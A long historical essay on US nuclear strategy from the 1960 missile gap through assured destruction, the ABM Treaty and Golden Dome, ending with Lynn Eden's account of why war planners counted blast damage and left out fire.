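Politicians turned the forecasts into a ratio of Soviet to American missiles. The Shmoop study guide *Science & Technology in Cold War* quotes a 1960 speech in Florida in which John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union would soon be "outproducing us two or three to one" in missiles. The American Prospect describes the gap as a critical election theme for the Democrats. Kennedy tied it to the danger of a surprise attack on the American retaliatory force, which was the Gaither panel's real concern. But that danger depended on how Soviet missiles compared with American bases, warning systems and alert levels. Kennedy's ratio compared only the two countries' missiles and left out the American bomber force, which was far larger than the Soviet one.

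Kennedy may have known that the claim was shaky. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that the CIA's director briefed him on the missile gap in the middle of the campaign. But CORONA, the American spy satellite, flew its first successful mission only in late August 1960, and official forecasts of Soviet missiles for 1963 still ran well into the hundreds. *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1972), an article drawn from a Brookings and Carnegie study, concludes that Kennedy's officials genuinely feared falling behind. Kennedy himself said that in an age of uncertainty he wanted to "err on the side of security", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

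That is a reasonable argument for taking precautions. In 1960 nobody could rule out a large Soviet missile force, and being wrong could have been disastrous. But the argument is stronger for protecting bombers than for matching the number of Soviet missiles, because more warning helps bombers survive however many missiles the Soviets have.

McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more Polaris missile submarines, for a total of 29, for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs twice as fast, and for more bombers on alert. Estimates of Soviet launchers kept falling that summer. In an assessment published by the Office of the Historian, intelligence officials said their June figure of 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high, because they had assumed steady deployment and the evidence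 no longer supported that.

The new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, came on 21 September 1961. The agencies wrote that they now had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The declassified text leaves out how they got it, but the satellites had photographed the missile sites. The agencies found only a few ICBM complexes and put the force at 10 to 25 launchers. They reasoned that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to build only a small number of their first, cumbersome ICBM and wait for a better one. The true number of launchers was probably lower, with about four at Plesetsk in northern Russia and a few more on the test range. The estimate's forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 turned out to be roughly right.

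A month later Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, publicly announced that the United States had some 600 heavy bombers, many more medium bombers, six Polaris submarines with 96 missiles, and dozens of ICBMs. By the agencies' count, the missile gap favored the United States.

The claim of a missile gap did not lock in. The government abandoned it within a year of the election, when the evidence went against it, though Air Force intelligence still estimated that there were about 50 Soviet launchers. But the American buildup continued. The Polaris programme kept its ten extra submarines and grew to 41, and the Minuteman force grew to 1,000 missiles. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* (2005), McNamara's Pentagon did cut the planned Minuteman force from 2,000 to 1,000 and stop the B-70 bomber. Yet in December 1962, more than a year after the government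 had abandoned the claim, McNamara privately advised Kennedy to take the strategic requirement and "double it and buy it".

### Action and reaction

McNamara later turned the episode into a theory. On 18 September 1967, in a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco, he said the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if he had known Soviet plans more accurately. He thought the current Soviet build-up was partly a response to the American one. Michael Krepon's *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) reprints the central passage, in which McNamara argued that a build-up by either side, or even the realistic possibility of one, must bring a response from the other, whatever their intentions: "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race."

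In this theory, an arms race can happen even if neither side wants superiority, because cautious planners prepare for the worst. In *Mutual Deterrence*, an abridged text of his speech, McNamara (1967) said that security meant assuming "a worst plausible case" about the enemy's forces and intentions.

A small invented model shows how much worst-case assumptions can increase the number of missiles each side builds. Suppose each side wants 400 missiles to survive an attack, and each enemy missile can destroy half a missile on average. A side facing y enemy missiles then needs 400 + ½y. If both sides count correctly, both stop at 800. If each plans against 50 percent more missiles than the other has, both stop at 1,600. If each plans against double the real number, no pair of forces satisfies both sides, and building never ends.

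In the model, one side's new missiles hardly matter to the other if silos protect missiles well, because each attacking missile destroys few of them. Once a missile carries several accurate warheads, known as MIRVs, it can destroy more than one silo, and an arms race can begin even if both sides have perfect information. Missile defence raises the number of missiles that must survive above 400, because fewer of the survivors will get through. Krepon finds that the pattern was strongest in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when these two technologies were maturing.

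McNamara applied the theory to defences first. According to the University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, he argued in the speech that a heavy anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would push the Soviet Union to add enough missiles to cancel it. He also announced a lighter system aimed at China. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972, Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made the same argument, testifying that the limit would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles.

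### Wohlstetter's objection

In his 1974 *Foreign Policy* essay "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?", Albert Wohlstetter attacked the belief that American officials habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the build-up on both sides. He accepted that each side watched the other, but he tested the claim of habitual exaggeration against the public record.

He collected the 51 forecasts of Soviet strategic forces that secretaries of defence had given Congress through the 1960s and compared them with what the Soviet Union built. The low end of the forecast range never exceeded the actual number, the middle did so twice, and the high end did so only nine times. The secret estimates also tended to be too low. In a March 1963 estimate printed by the Office of the Historian, the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers. Air & Space Forces Magazine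 reports that the CIA later expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by 1970, against an eventual 1,440, and that Air Force intelligence disagreed. The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, acknowledges that the agencies underestimated ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s.

The American total, meanwhile, had stopped growing. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023), in *A Misleading Metaphor*, quote Wohlstetter's refusal to speak of a race between "parties moving in quite different directions". They also cite two secret studies of the classified record, a 1973 RAND study and a 1981 official history, which found that reactions were slow, selective and seldom imitative. Harold Brown, President Carter's Secretary of Defense and a supporter of arms control, told Congress, "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

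Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, take this case furthest. They find almost no evidence that others matched American restraint, and suggest that the 1972 treaty freed Soviet money for offensive missiles. Their interviews are mostly with former officials who had built or defended the programmes at issue. They also argue chiefly against a version of the narrative in which the United States always leads, whereas McNamara had described mutual influence. The 1981 history, which they quote, found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about both action–reaction cycles and inexorable Soviet designs.

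### The replies

Paul Warnke, who later became Carter's chief arms negotiator, answered Wohlstetter in *Foreign Policy* with an essay that the editors titled "Apes on a Treadmill". He argued that if the United States bought weapons to bargain with, the Soviets would only respond with comparable ones, and that it could safely step off first and see whether Moscow followed. He was proposing an experiment and did not address the forecasts.

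A better reply is that American intelligence guessed too high or too low depending on the weapon and the decade, and Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts come from a period when the most visible number was exceeding expectations. The New York Review of Books argued during the later treaty debates that officials had usually overestimated the danger. Its main example was a supposed vast Soviet ABM system that never appeared, a false alarm that helped to justify MIRVs. In the 1970s American analysts again guessed too high, this time about the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, concludes that the Soviet Union never had the feared ability to destroy American missiles in their silos.

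Low forecasts also do not show that the Soviet Union was ignoring the United States. The CIA's history blames the underestimates on a failure to see what Soviet leaders would sacrifice "to match or exceed" American missile deployments. If they were trying to match those deployments, they were reacting to the United States, a few years late. A 1995 Pentagon study cited by Trachtenberg and colleagues points to another cause of the buildup, the Soviet defence industry's need for steady production, but it also found that the Soviets responded to improvements in the quality of American weapons.

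The Soviet build-up past 1,054 American ICBMs remains strong evidence against the hope that capping one side's launchers would lead the other side to cap its own. Whether it also shows that American restraint went unrewarded depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. From 1970 the United States was fitting several warheads to many of its missiles, so its warheads multiplied while the number of launchers stayed the same. H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* discusses Brendan Green's argument that American leaders deliberately capped quantity and competed in technology, where they were stronger. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, seems to get the balance about right. He agreed with Wohlstetter that the phrase "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, yet described each country as "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programmes. The evidence suggests that the two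 arsenals influenced each other, but not regularly enough to predict either one.

### One rival and one count

The forecasts of 1958–60 overestimated the Soviet ICBM force and those of the mid-1960s underestimated it, but analysts reached both by much the same reasoning. They estimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would build against the United States largely by looking at American forces. In 1960 SAC's bases were exposed and a few hundred missiles might disarm it, so analysts thought the Soviet Union would likely build a few hundred. By 1963 the Americans had silos and submarines, and the Soviet Union could not afford enough missiles to disarm them, so analysts presumed that Soviet planners would settle for fewer. Analysts had good reason to watch the ICBM, since it gave the least warning of any weapon. But their method assumed that Soviet leaders were thinking about almost nothing except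 the American arsenal.

The Soviet Union was also building missiles that could reach Europe. The September 1961 estimate that lowered the ICBM count to 10–25 launchers also confirmed 250 to 300 operational launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets. The agencies had forecast that force accurately a year and a half earlier, but it played little part in the argument over the gap because the missiles could not reach America. American voters heard that the Soviet Union was racing ahead in missiles and then that it was not, though West Germans could correctly have been told that it had been building hundreds of them all along.

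The same confusion affected later totals. In October 1972 the agencies counted 1,527 Soviet ICBM launchers, according to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault. They noted that 120 of these, at two sites in Ukraine, might be meant for targets in Europe, but included them because the missiles could reach the United States.

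## Assured destruction: from budget yardstick to doctrine

The intelligence estimate that ended the missile gap was issued on 21 September 1961. Within days McNamara sent the White House his plan for American strategic forces up to 1967. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in silos by then, but McNamara proposed 900. The Soviet missile count no longer justified buying thousands, but it didn't determine how many would be enough. McNamara's eventual answer, assured destruction, began as a test for budget requests. It became the best-known description of American nuclear strategy, although the officers who wrote the war plans never followed it.

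### Cities or forces

In his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara rejected minimum deterrence, a force that could destroy Soviet cities in retaliation and do little else. He wanted to be able to hit the remaining Soviet bombers and missiles if deterrence failed, and he thought a force good only against cities would do less to protect Europe. He also rejected a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He judged this almost certainly impossible, because the United States could not find Soviet submarines at sea and the Soviets could protect their missiles cheaply. He chose a force that could strike back at Soviet forces while holding a protected reserve to threaten Soviet cities.

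His staff worked from a list of Soviet targets for 1967, with 200 in cities and between 1,150 and 2,000 military ones. They compared McNamara's force with the larger one the services wanted by estimating what share of each type of target each force would destroy after a surprise Soviet attack.

| Per cent destroyed, 1967 | McNamara's force, median case | Services' force, median case | McNamara's force, pessimistic case | Services' force, pessimistic case |
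|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industry | 79 | 79 | 68 | 68 |
| Bomber bases | 94 | 99 | 81 | 99 |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82 | 97 | 43 | 97 |
| ICBM silos | 7 | 25 | 1 | 5 |

The services' force would have cost about $10 billion more over five years. McNamara told Kennedy that the extra money bought very little additional destruction. That was true for cities, against which the two forces did equally well, but not for unprotected missile sites in the pessimistic case, where the larger force destroyed more than twice as many. Whether the $10 billion seemed well spent depended on which row of the table a reader thought mattered.

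For the next year McNamara leaned towards the military rows. He told NATO ministers in Athens in May 1962, and graduating students at Ann Arbor in June, that the alliance's main aim in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population." This "no cities" policy gave Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities, because the United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy theirs.

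The policy had no natural limit, because every new Soviet missile was a new target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), McNamara's aide William Kaufmann recalled that the Strategic Air Command asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles after the Ann Arbor speech. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" That November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told McNamara in a memorandum printed by the Office of the Historian that a first-strike capability was "both feasible and desirable". They conceded that it could not save the United States from serious damage, but wanted enough capability to come out of a war ahead.

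### The turn of 1963

By August 1963 the Pentagon's budget papers justified the missile force by its ability to destroy so much of Soviet society, even in bad conditions, that no rational leader would attack. Carl Kaysen, the deputy to Kennedy's national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, compared these papers with the earlier ones in a comment that the Office of the Historian has published. McNamara had justified the planned force in 1961 by its ability to hit Soviet forces, in 1962 by its ability to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction. Over those years the planned missile total went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972, while the estimate of the most urgent Soviet targets fell from 1,225 to 750. Kaysen suspected that Enthoven would answer his criticism by changing the rationale again but not the figures.

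Kaysen also questioned how pessimistic the Pentagon's pessimistic case should be. It assumed that six separate things would all go as badly as the evidence allowed. Even if each had a 50% chance of going that badly, which he thought far too high, the chance that all six would was only 1 in 64.

In December 1963 the budget director, Kermit Gordon, used the Pentagon's own numbers to argue for slower purchases. The test at that point was the ability to destroy 150 Soviet cities, kill 30 per cent of the population (68 million people) and destroy half of industry. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963) included a table of what American forces could do in 1969.

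| Minuteman missiles | Killed, expected case (%) | Industry destroyed, expected case (%) | Killed, pessimistic case (%) | Industry destroyed, pessimistic case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 57 | 17 | 30 |
| 950 | 69 | 82 | 29 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 87 | 30 | 51 |
| 1,200 | 71 | 89 | 32 | 53 |
| 1,400 | 72 | 90 | 33 | 54 |

In the expected case, bombers and submarines passed the test without any Minuteman missiles. In the pessimistic case, 1,000 Minuteman missiles just passed it, killing 68 million people, the number the test required. This may be a coincidence, but the test made a force of about 1,000 missiles look necessary, and a slightly lower threshold would have made that force look larger than needed.

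McNamara had asked for 1,200 Minuteman missiles, and soon settled on 1,000. In *Danger and Survival* (1988), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011), Bundy wrote that McNamara was choosing "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The alternatives with political support were the Air Force's proposals, which ranged from 2,400 to 10,000.

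Kennedy's own staff thought the number too high. In a 1986 interview, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen said that he and the president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had calculated that five or six hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough. He thought the missile gap campaign and the Air Force's demands had both influenced McNamara. Kaysen did not press the point in 1963 either, partly because he did not want to present "a target to Goldwaterism" before an election in which Senator Barry Goldwater was expected to attack the administration as weak on defence.

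Kaufmann was blunter about the test itself. In 1996 he called assured destruction a "white lie" and said, "It was a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily." Kaysen remembered the argument with Enthoven's office as a real intellectual disagreement about risks. The two accounts can both be right, because McNamara's analysts believed that a surviving force able to wreck the Soviet Union would deter an attack, and they also needed a number they could use to stop the Air Force's requests from growing.

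### The 400-megaton calculation

In December 1964 McNamara set out the idea in full for President Johnson, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He gave the strategic forces two objectives. "Assured Destruction" was the ability to destroy the Soviet Union and China as viable societies after a well-executed surprise attack. "Damage Limitation" was the ability to reduce the harm to the United States if war came anyway. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction the first objective required, but he thought it reasonable to assume that killing 55 million people, about a quarter of the Soviet population, and destroying more than two-thirds of industry would be enough.

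His analysts then calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do if they reached Soviet cities. The last column below, worked out from the others, shows how many people each extra warhead would kill.

| Warheads delivered (one megaton each) | People killed (millions) | Share of population (%) | Industry destroyed (%) | Extra deaths per extra warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11 | 50 | 250,000 |
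| 200 | 46 | 19 | 65 | 210,000 |
| 400 | 68 | 28 | 74 | 110,000 |
| 800 | 94 | 39 | 77 | 65,000 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45 | 79 | 38,000 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49 | 80 | 23,000 |

Enthoven and Smith published a later version of these estimates in their 1971 book. According to the Office of the Historian's summary, 100 megatons would kill 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200 megatons, the losses would rise to 21 per cent of the population and 72 per cent of industry. These figures start higher than those of 1964 but show similar diminishing returns.

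The returns diminish because planners aim at the largest cities first. The ten largest Soviet cities held 8 per cent of the population and 25 per cent of industry. The hundred largest held 24 per cent of the population and 64 per cent of industry, and the next hundred added only 6 percentage points of population and 9 of industry. After about 850 warheads, planners would be using a megaton on each town of fewer than 20,000 people.

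The curve for industry destroyed bends sharply at about 400 warheads, and doubling the attack to 800 adds only three percentage points. The curve for people killed has no such bend, since every doubling from 100 warheads to 1,600 adds between 8 and 11 points. Someone who cared mainly about industry would therefore stop at about 400 warheads, but someone who cared mainly about population would find no obvious place to stop. When Enthoven spoke of getting to "the flat of the curve", Kaysen asked how flat it had to be.

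Major W. Y. Smith, an officer on the White House staff, raised a related problem in 1963 in *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*. He pointed out that a buyer should stop when the next unit is worth less than it costs, not simply when returns diminish. On the Pentagon's figures for limiting damage, another 450 Minuteman missiles would cost $2.7 billion and might save 45 million American and West European lives, or about $62 a life. Smith thought it somewhat absurd to put a price on lives, but he saw that the method led to it. At $62 a life, diminishing returns were not a reason to stop buying missiles.

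The table has a larger gap, which is that it doesn't describe the person to be deterred. It gives the effects of bombs on cities, but the damage needed to deter a Soviet leader depends on what he expects to happen if he holds back. In RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), Wohlstetter and Rowen had argued that ten million Russian dead might not deter an attack if Soviet leaders thought that waiting would risk far more. In calmer times a much smaller threat might be enough. Bundy argued in 1969 that any real political leader would see the loss of even one city as a catastrophic blunder. McNamara's threshold had little to do with fear. By the 1964 figures, for example, a Soviet fallout shelter programme would have cut the deaths from 400 warheads from 68 million to 51 million, or 21 per cent of the population. The attack would then have failed McNamara's test, but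 it is hard to imagine a leader who would be deterred by 68 million deaths and not by 51 million.

The percentages required for assured destruction changed several times. In late 1963 the test was the destruction of 30 per cent of the population and half of industry. A year later it was about a quarter of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. By December 1966 it was 20 to 30 per cent of the population and half of industry, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). Enthoven and Smith gave the final version as 20 to 25 per cent and half.

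These changes made little difference to the size of the force, because the planned force easily passed every version of the test. McNamara calculated in 1964 that after a Soviet first strike the surviving missiles alone could kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of industry. He could therefore use the test to refuse new weapons. He showed Johnson that any one of three forces could attack the 150 largest cities by itself: 540 Minuteman missiles, 640 Polaris missiles, or 160 B-52s with a new short-range missile. The B-52s would cost $1.8 billion over five years. The new bomber the Air Force wanted would cost at least $6 billion to do the same job, and McNamara declined to develop it.

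### From budget test to public doctrine

McNamara began to use the term "assured destruction" in public in 1965. In his San Francisco speech of September 1967, he called it "the very essence of the whole deterrence concept". He said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. In his own table, the figures had been 28 per cent of the population and 74 per cent of industry. He no longer presented assured destruction as a way to judge purchases, and his listeners could reasonably conclude that the United States planned to answer an attack by destroying Soviet cities.

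The military chiefs had noticed the change earlier. In April 1966 their chairman asked his staff to collect everything McNamara had said about nuclear war into one document. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) concluded that he had "outwardly fallen back" from "no cities". The staff also noted that the total defence budget had risen from $44.9 billion in fiscal 1962 to $61.4 billion in fiscal 1967, while spending on strategic offensive forces had fallen from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion. They suspected that the cost of Vietnam explained part of the shift. These figures suggest that the test was having the effect Kaufmann said McNamara wanted.

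In 1969 Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a New York research organisation, pointed out that assured destruction would be mutual, and added the word to make the acronym MAD. He accepted that technology might force the United States and the Soviet Union to live this way for a time, but objected to making it a goal. McNamara eventually adopted the term, and a recent proposal for AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), takes its name from it.

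### The case against missile defence

Assured destruction became most firmly fixed in the argument over defending cities, which McNamara had worked out in 1964. If the United States spent $20 billion on a balanced mix of shelters, missile defences and missiles aimed at Soviet forces, 54 per cent of Americans would survive an attack on their cities. Another $10 billion would raise the share to 62 per cent, but the Soviet Union could cancel the gain with about 250 more missiles, at a cost of perhaps $6 billion. A further $10 billion would raise it to 68 per cent, and $5 billion of Soviet missiles would cancel that. To make sure that 80 per cent survived, the United States would have to spend about four times as much as the Soviet Union spent to prevent it.

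The reasoning is strongest for ambitious defences. At the low end, McNamara found that spending $5 billion on fallout shelters would cut American deaths from about 160 million to 120 million, and that achieving the same number of survivors without shelters would cost two or three times as much. He therefore recommended shelters, but the country never built the full programme.

It also assumed that Soviet leaders would want to restore their ability to destroy American cities, as McNamara would have in their place, though he wrote that they might not react. The Soviet Union was spending the equivalent of $6–8 billion a year on defences against bombers, which suggests that its leaders cared a great deal about limiting damage to their own country. McNamara considered this spending their greatest military mistake in over a decade. The Soviet Union had also started to deploy anti-missile defences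 around Moscow, which the Joint Chiefs wanted to match.

The two sides argued their cases before Johnson in Austin in December 1966. According to the *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas* (1966), the chiefs wanted to defend 25 cities with Nike-X, the Army's anti-missile system, and thought this could save 30 to 50 million lives. General John McConnell of the Air Force told his colleagues they were dealing with "the descendants of Genghis Khan", as the Office of the Historian records. McNamara replied by describing the likely Soviet response. He told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for testifying against a full system, but that deploying it would still be wrong. In 1967 Johnson settled for the light system aimed at China, an option McNamara had kept open in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY67-71 SRF* (1965).

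Nixon accepted the argument that more missiles could quickly overwhelm any defence then available. In May 1972 he and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences and limited each country to two sites with up to 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The United States finished its single site, in North Dakota, and shut it down within months.

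The treaty meets all three parts of the test for a hardened frame. Diplomats, senators and a large public movement had taken up an argument that began in McNamara's office, and the treaty made it law. The treaty then survived evidence that seemed to count against it. Kissinger had said that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to build offensive missiles, but the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for more than a decade. Supporters could reply that it would have added even more if it had faced American defences, which nobody can check. The treaty also outlasted the Soviet Union by ten years.

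### The war plan

The frame had far less effect on the nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The version that took effect in autumn 1962 followed the "no cities" policy. It aimed most weapons at Soviet forces and only 18 per cent at cities and industry, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McNamara announced the change to assured destruction in February 1965 but left the plan as it was.

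He explained his reason for this to Johnson in 1964 but not in San Francisco. Once about 400 warheads had reached Soviet cities, more would add little. Bombers attacking military targets would kill about as many people through fallout alone as they would by attacking the remaining cities. It therefore made more sense to use the rest of the force to limit damage. Assured destruction was a rule about how many weapons had to survive and did not specify where most of them should be aimed.

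The 1962 plan allotted nearly a fifth of its weapons to cities and industry, so General Russell Dougherty, who later commanded SAC, overstated the case when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine, "We never targeted cities." Dougherty also conceded that strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions of civilians, because many of the targets were near cities and inaccurate missiles needed large warheads. For people living near an airfield outside Kiev, the war plan would have differed little from the declaratory policy.

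Official policy then moved towards the plan. In 1970 Nixon asked Congress whether a president's only option should be to order the mass killing of enemy civilians, knowing that Americans would be slaughtered in return. In 1974 his administration adopted a policy of limited nuclear options, which included smaller strikes on military targets to try to end a war early. Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense, said that in most circumstances a threat to destroy all of an opponent's cities would have credibility "close to zero". In July 1980 President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which called for the ability to attack Soviet forces and political leaders while keeping a large reserve. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, still called assured destruction the "bedrock of nuclear deterrence" and said the new strategy was less of a break than people claimed.

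The 1970s dispute over vulnerable missile silos also shows how much influence the frame had lost. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* cites an estimate that submarines and bombers could by themselves have destroyed more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value. That was enough by McNamara's yardstick, but many people in Washington had stopped using it.

### Did it matter?

The case for assured destruction is that it helped McNamara refuse a larger missile force. With a counterforce yardstick, the Air Force could justify 2,400 missiles or 10,000. Using assured destruction, McNamara bought 1,000 and held the number there, and no later president raised it. The ABM Treaty also spared both countries a costly competition in defences and made each a little less afraid that the other could strike first and survive. Defenders can add that a crude rule is useful in a bureaucracy. Any senator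 could understand it, and the services could not use it to justify more missiles by finding more targets.

But the limit applied to launchers. McNamara's later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, on forces for 1968–72, kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles but planned to fit 400 of them with several separately aimed warheads each. It also planned a new submarine missile that would carry many more. He wanted these partly to get past Soviet defences, so his own test helped to justify them. Kaysen and Gordon pointed out that the test could also have supported far fewer missiles. McNamara used it to resist the Air Force, which wanted more, and it also protected him from people who wanted less.

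The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think that mutual assured destruction (MAD) never governed American policy. They argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that a secure second strike is harder to build and easier to lose than believers in MAD suppose, so states keep trying to disarm each other. In a 2006 article they modelled a surprise American strike on Russia's neglected forces and found that it would have a good chance of destroying all of Russia's long-range weapons. The war plans and the directives of 1974 and 1980 fit their argument well. The model supports a narrower claim, because it assumes that Russia is not on alert and because a president would need to be almost certain of success before relying on such a strike.

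Lieber and Press are right about targeting and much of weapons design, but their account fits launcher purchases and missile defence less well. Many American engineers and generals wanted to defend the country's cities, and for thirty years a treaty based on McNamara's argument stopped them.

### Missile defence after the treaty

In a May 2001 speech quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, President George W. Bush argued that the power to destroy any attacker was too "grim" a basis for security on its own. That December he gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it did so in June 2002. The defence he then built was small, designed to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, and Russia could still overwhelm it.

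The immediate effects were milder than supporters of the treaty had feared. In the month before the withdrawal took effect, the two countries agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to 2,200 or fewer by 2012. The reaction McNamara predicted may have come later. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target and a nuclear-powered torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Russia probably had other reasons for building them, including prestige and the interests of its weapons designers.

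In 2026 the United States is pursuing the wider aim that the treaty had ruled out. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against missile attack from any adversary, including Russia and China, and in May he put the cost of the project, now called Golden Dome, at $175 billion. The country's existing defence against ICBMs consists mainly of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that interceptors in orbit able to stop just one or two ICBMs from a country such as North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years.

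## Nuclear damage estimates that counted blast and left out fire

McNamara's tables showed what a given number of warheads would do to the Soviet Union as a whole. The officers who wrote the war plan needed a finer calculation to decide how many weapons to aim at each airfield, headquarters and factory. For decades they counted only the damage from blast, the wave of compressed air that knocks buildings down. They left out fire, although a large nuclear weapon can burn a much bigger area than it flattens.

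In her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the Stanford researcher Lynn Eden tried to explain why the estimates left out fire. In *City on Fire* (2004), a magazine article drawn from the book, she argued that the omission let planners demand a far larger arsenal than they needed. In her view, organisations build up knowledge about the problems they first set out to solve, then see later problems in the same terms. She calls this an organisational frame. According to a definition quoted by the historian of technology Thomas Hughes, a frame settles "what counts as problems", how people represent them, and what limits they put on the solutions.

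### Bombing factories and burning cities

Before the Second World War, American air officers hoped to win wars by destroying particular factories, power stations and rail yards with high-explosive bombs. They needed to know how heavy a bomb would bring down a given kind of building, and wartime analysts collected a great deal of data on this. *Whole World on Fire*, a summary from Eden's institute, CISAC, traces the later skill at predicting blast damage, and the ignorance about fire damage, to this doctrine.

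The air forces had plenty of experience of fire. British bombers started a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943, and American incendiary bombs burned about 16 square miles of Tokyo in one night in March 1945. But the people who studied fire afterwards worked mostly on protecting American cities. The National Security Resources Board's civil defence booklet *Fire Effects of Bombing Attacks* (1950) described the raids and the characteristics of firestorms. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of Eden's research papers, lists regular meetings of civil defence fire researchers in California from 1967 to 1974. They discussed burning debris, shelters and fire departments, and did not have to advise the Strategic Air Command on how many bombs to drop on a Soviet factory.

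Weapons testers kept fire out of their experiments. For a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, they built a wooden house and made it highly fire-resistant so that they could photograph the blast tearing it apart. This was sensible for measuring blast, since a burning house is poor evidence of blast damage, but it meant that one of the best-known tests of the period produced almost no information about how houses burn.

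### From a rating to a number of weapons

By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence analysts could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy using a system of vulnerability numbers, or VNs. The main part of a VN is a number for how much pressure the target can withstand. A letter indicates whether the pressure itself or the wind behind it does the damage, and a final digit adjusts for the longer push of a bigger weapon. Each step up in the pressure number means about a fifth more pressure. A target rated 12 has an even chance of severe damage at about 10 pounds per square inch (psi) above normal air pressure, and a target rated 20 at about 43 psi.

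The rating and the weapon's yield determine r, the distance within which the weapon will probably destroy the target. Planners put r and c, the weapon's typical miss distance, into the formula Wohlstetter and Hoffman used for bomber shelters to get P, the chance that one weapon succeeds. If P is too low, they add weapons until 1 − (1 − P)^n, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds, reaches their goal. They also allow for missiles that fail and bombers that the enemy shoots down.

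Suppose the goal is a 90 per cent chance of destroying a factory, and every weapon arrives.

| r as a multiple of c | Chance that one weapon succeeds | Weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 79% | 2 |
| 2 | 94% | 1 |

If fire doubles the distance at which a weapon destroys a factory, a planner who counts only blast will ask for four weapons where one would do. Counting fire saves no weapons against a missile in a buried concrete silo, because fire does not damage it. The saving also disappears when an attacking missile is so accurate that blast alone is almost certain to destroy an ordinary building, since the planner then adds a second weapon only in case the first fails to arrive. Even then, counting fire can reduce the number of weapons if one fire would burn several targets that planners had assigned to separate weapons.

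### A 300-kiloton explosion over the Pentagon

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. At a shopping and office complex 0.7 miles away, the flash would melt asphalt and set the insides of buildings on fire before the blast arrived with a pressure of 36 psi. At the airport, 1.6 miles away, aircraft interiors would burst into flames.

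The separate fires would then merge. Hot air rising over many square miles would pull in cooler air at hurricane speed, and these winds would drive the flames through the streets. Within tens of minutes, a mass fire would cover everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles of the Pentagon, an area of 40 to 65 square miles, and almost nobody inside would survive. Basements would protect people from some of the blast, but not from the heat and carbon monoxide.

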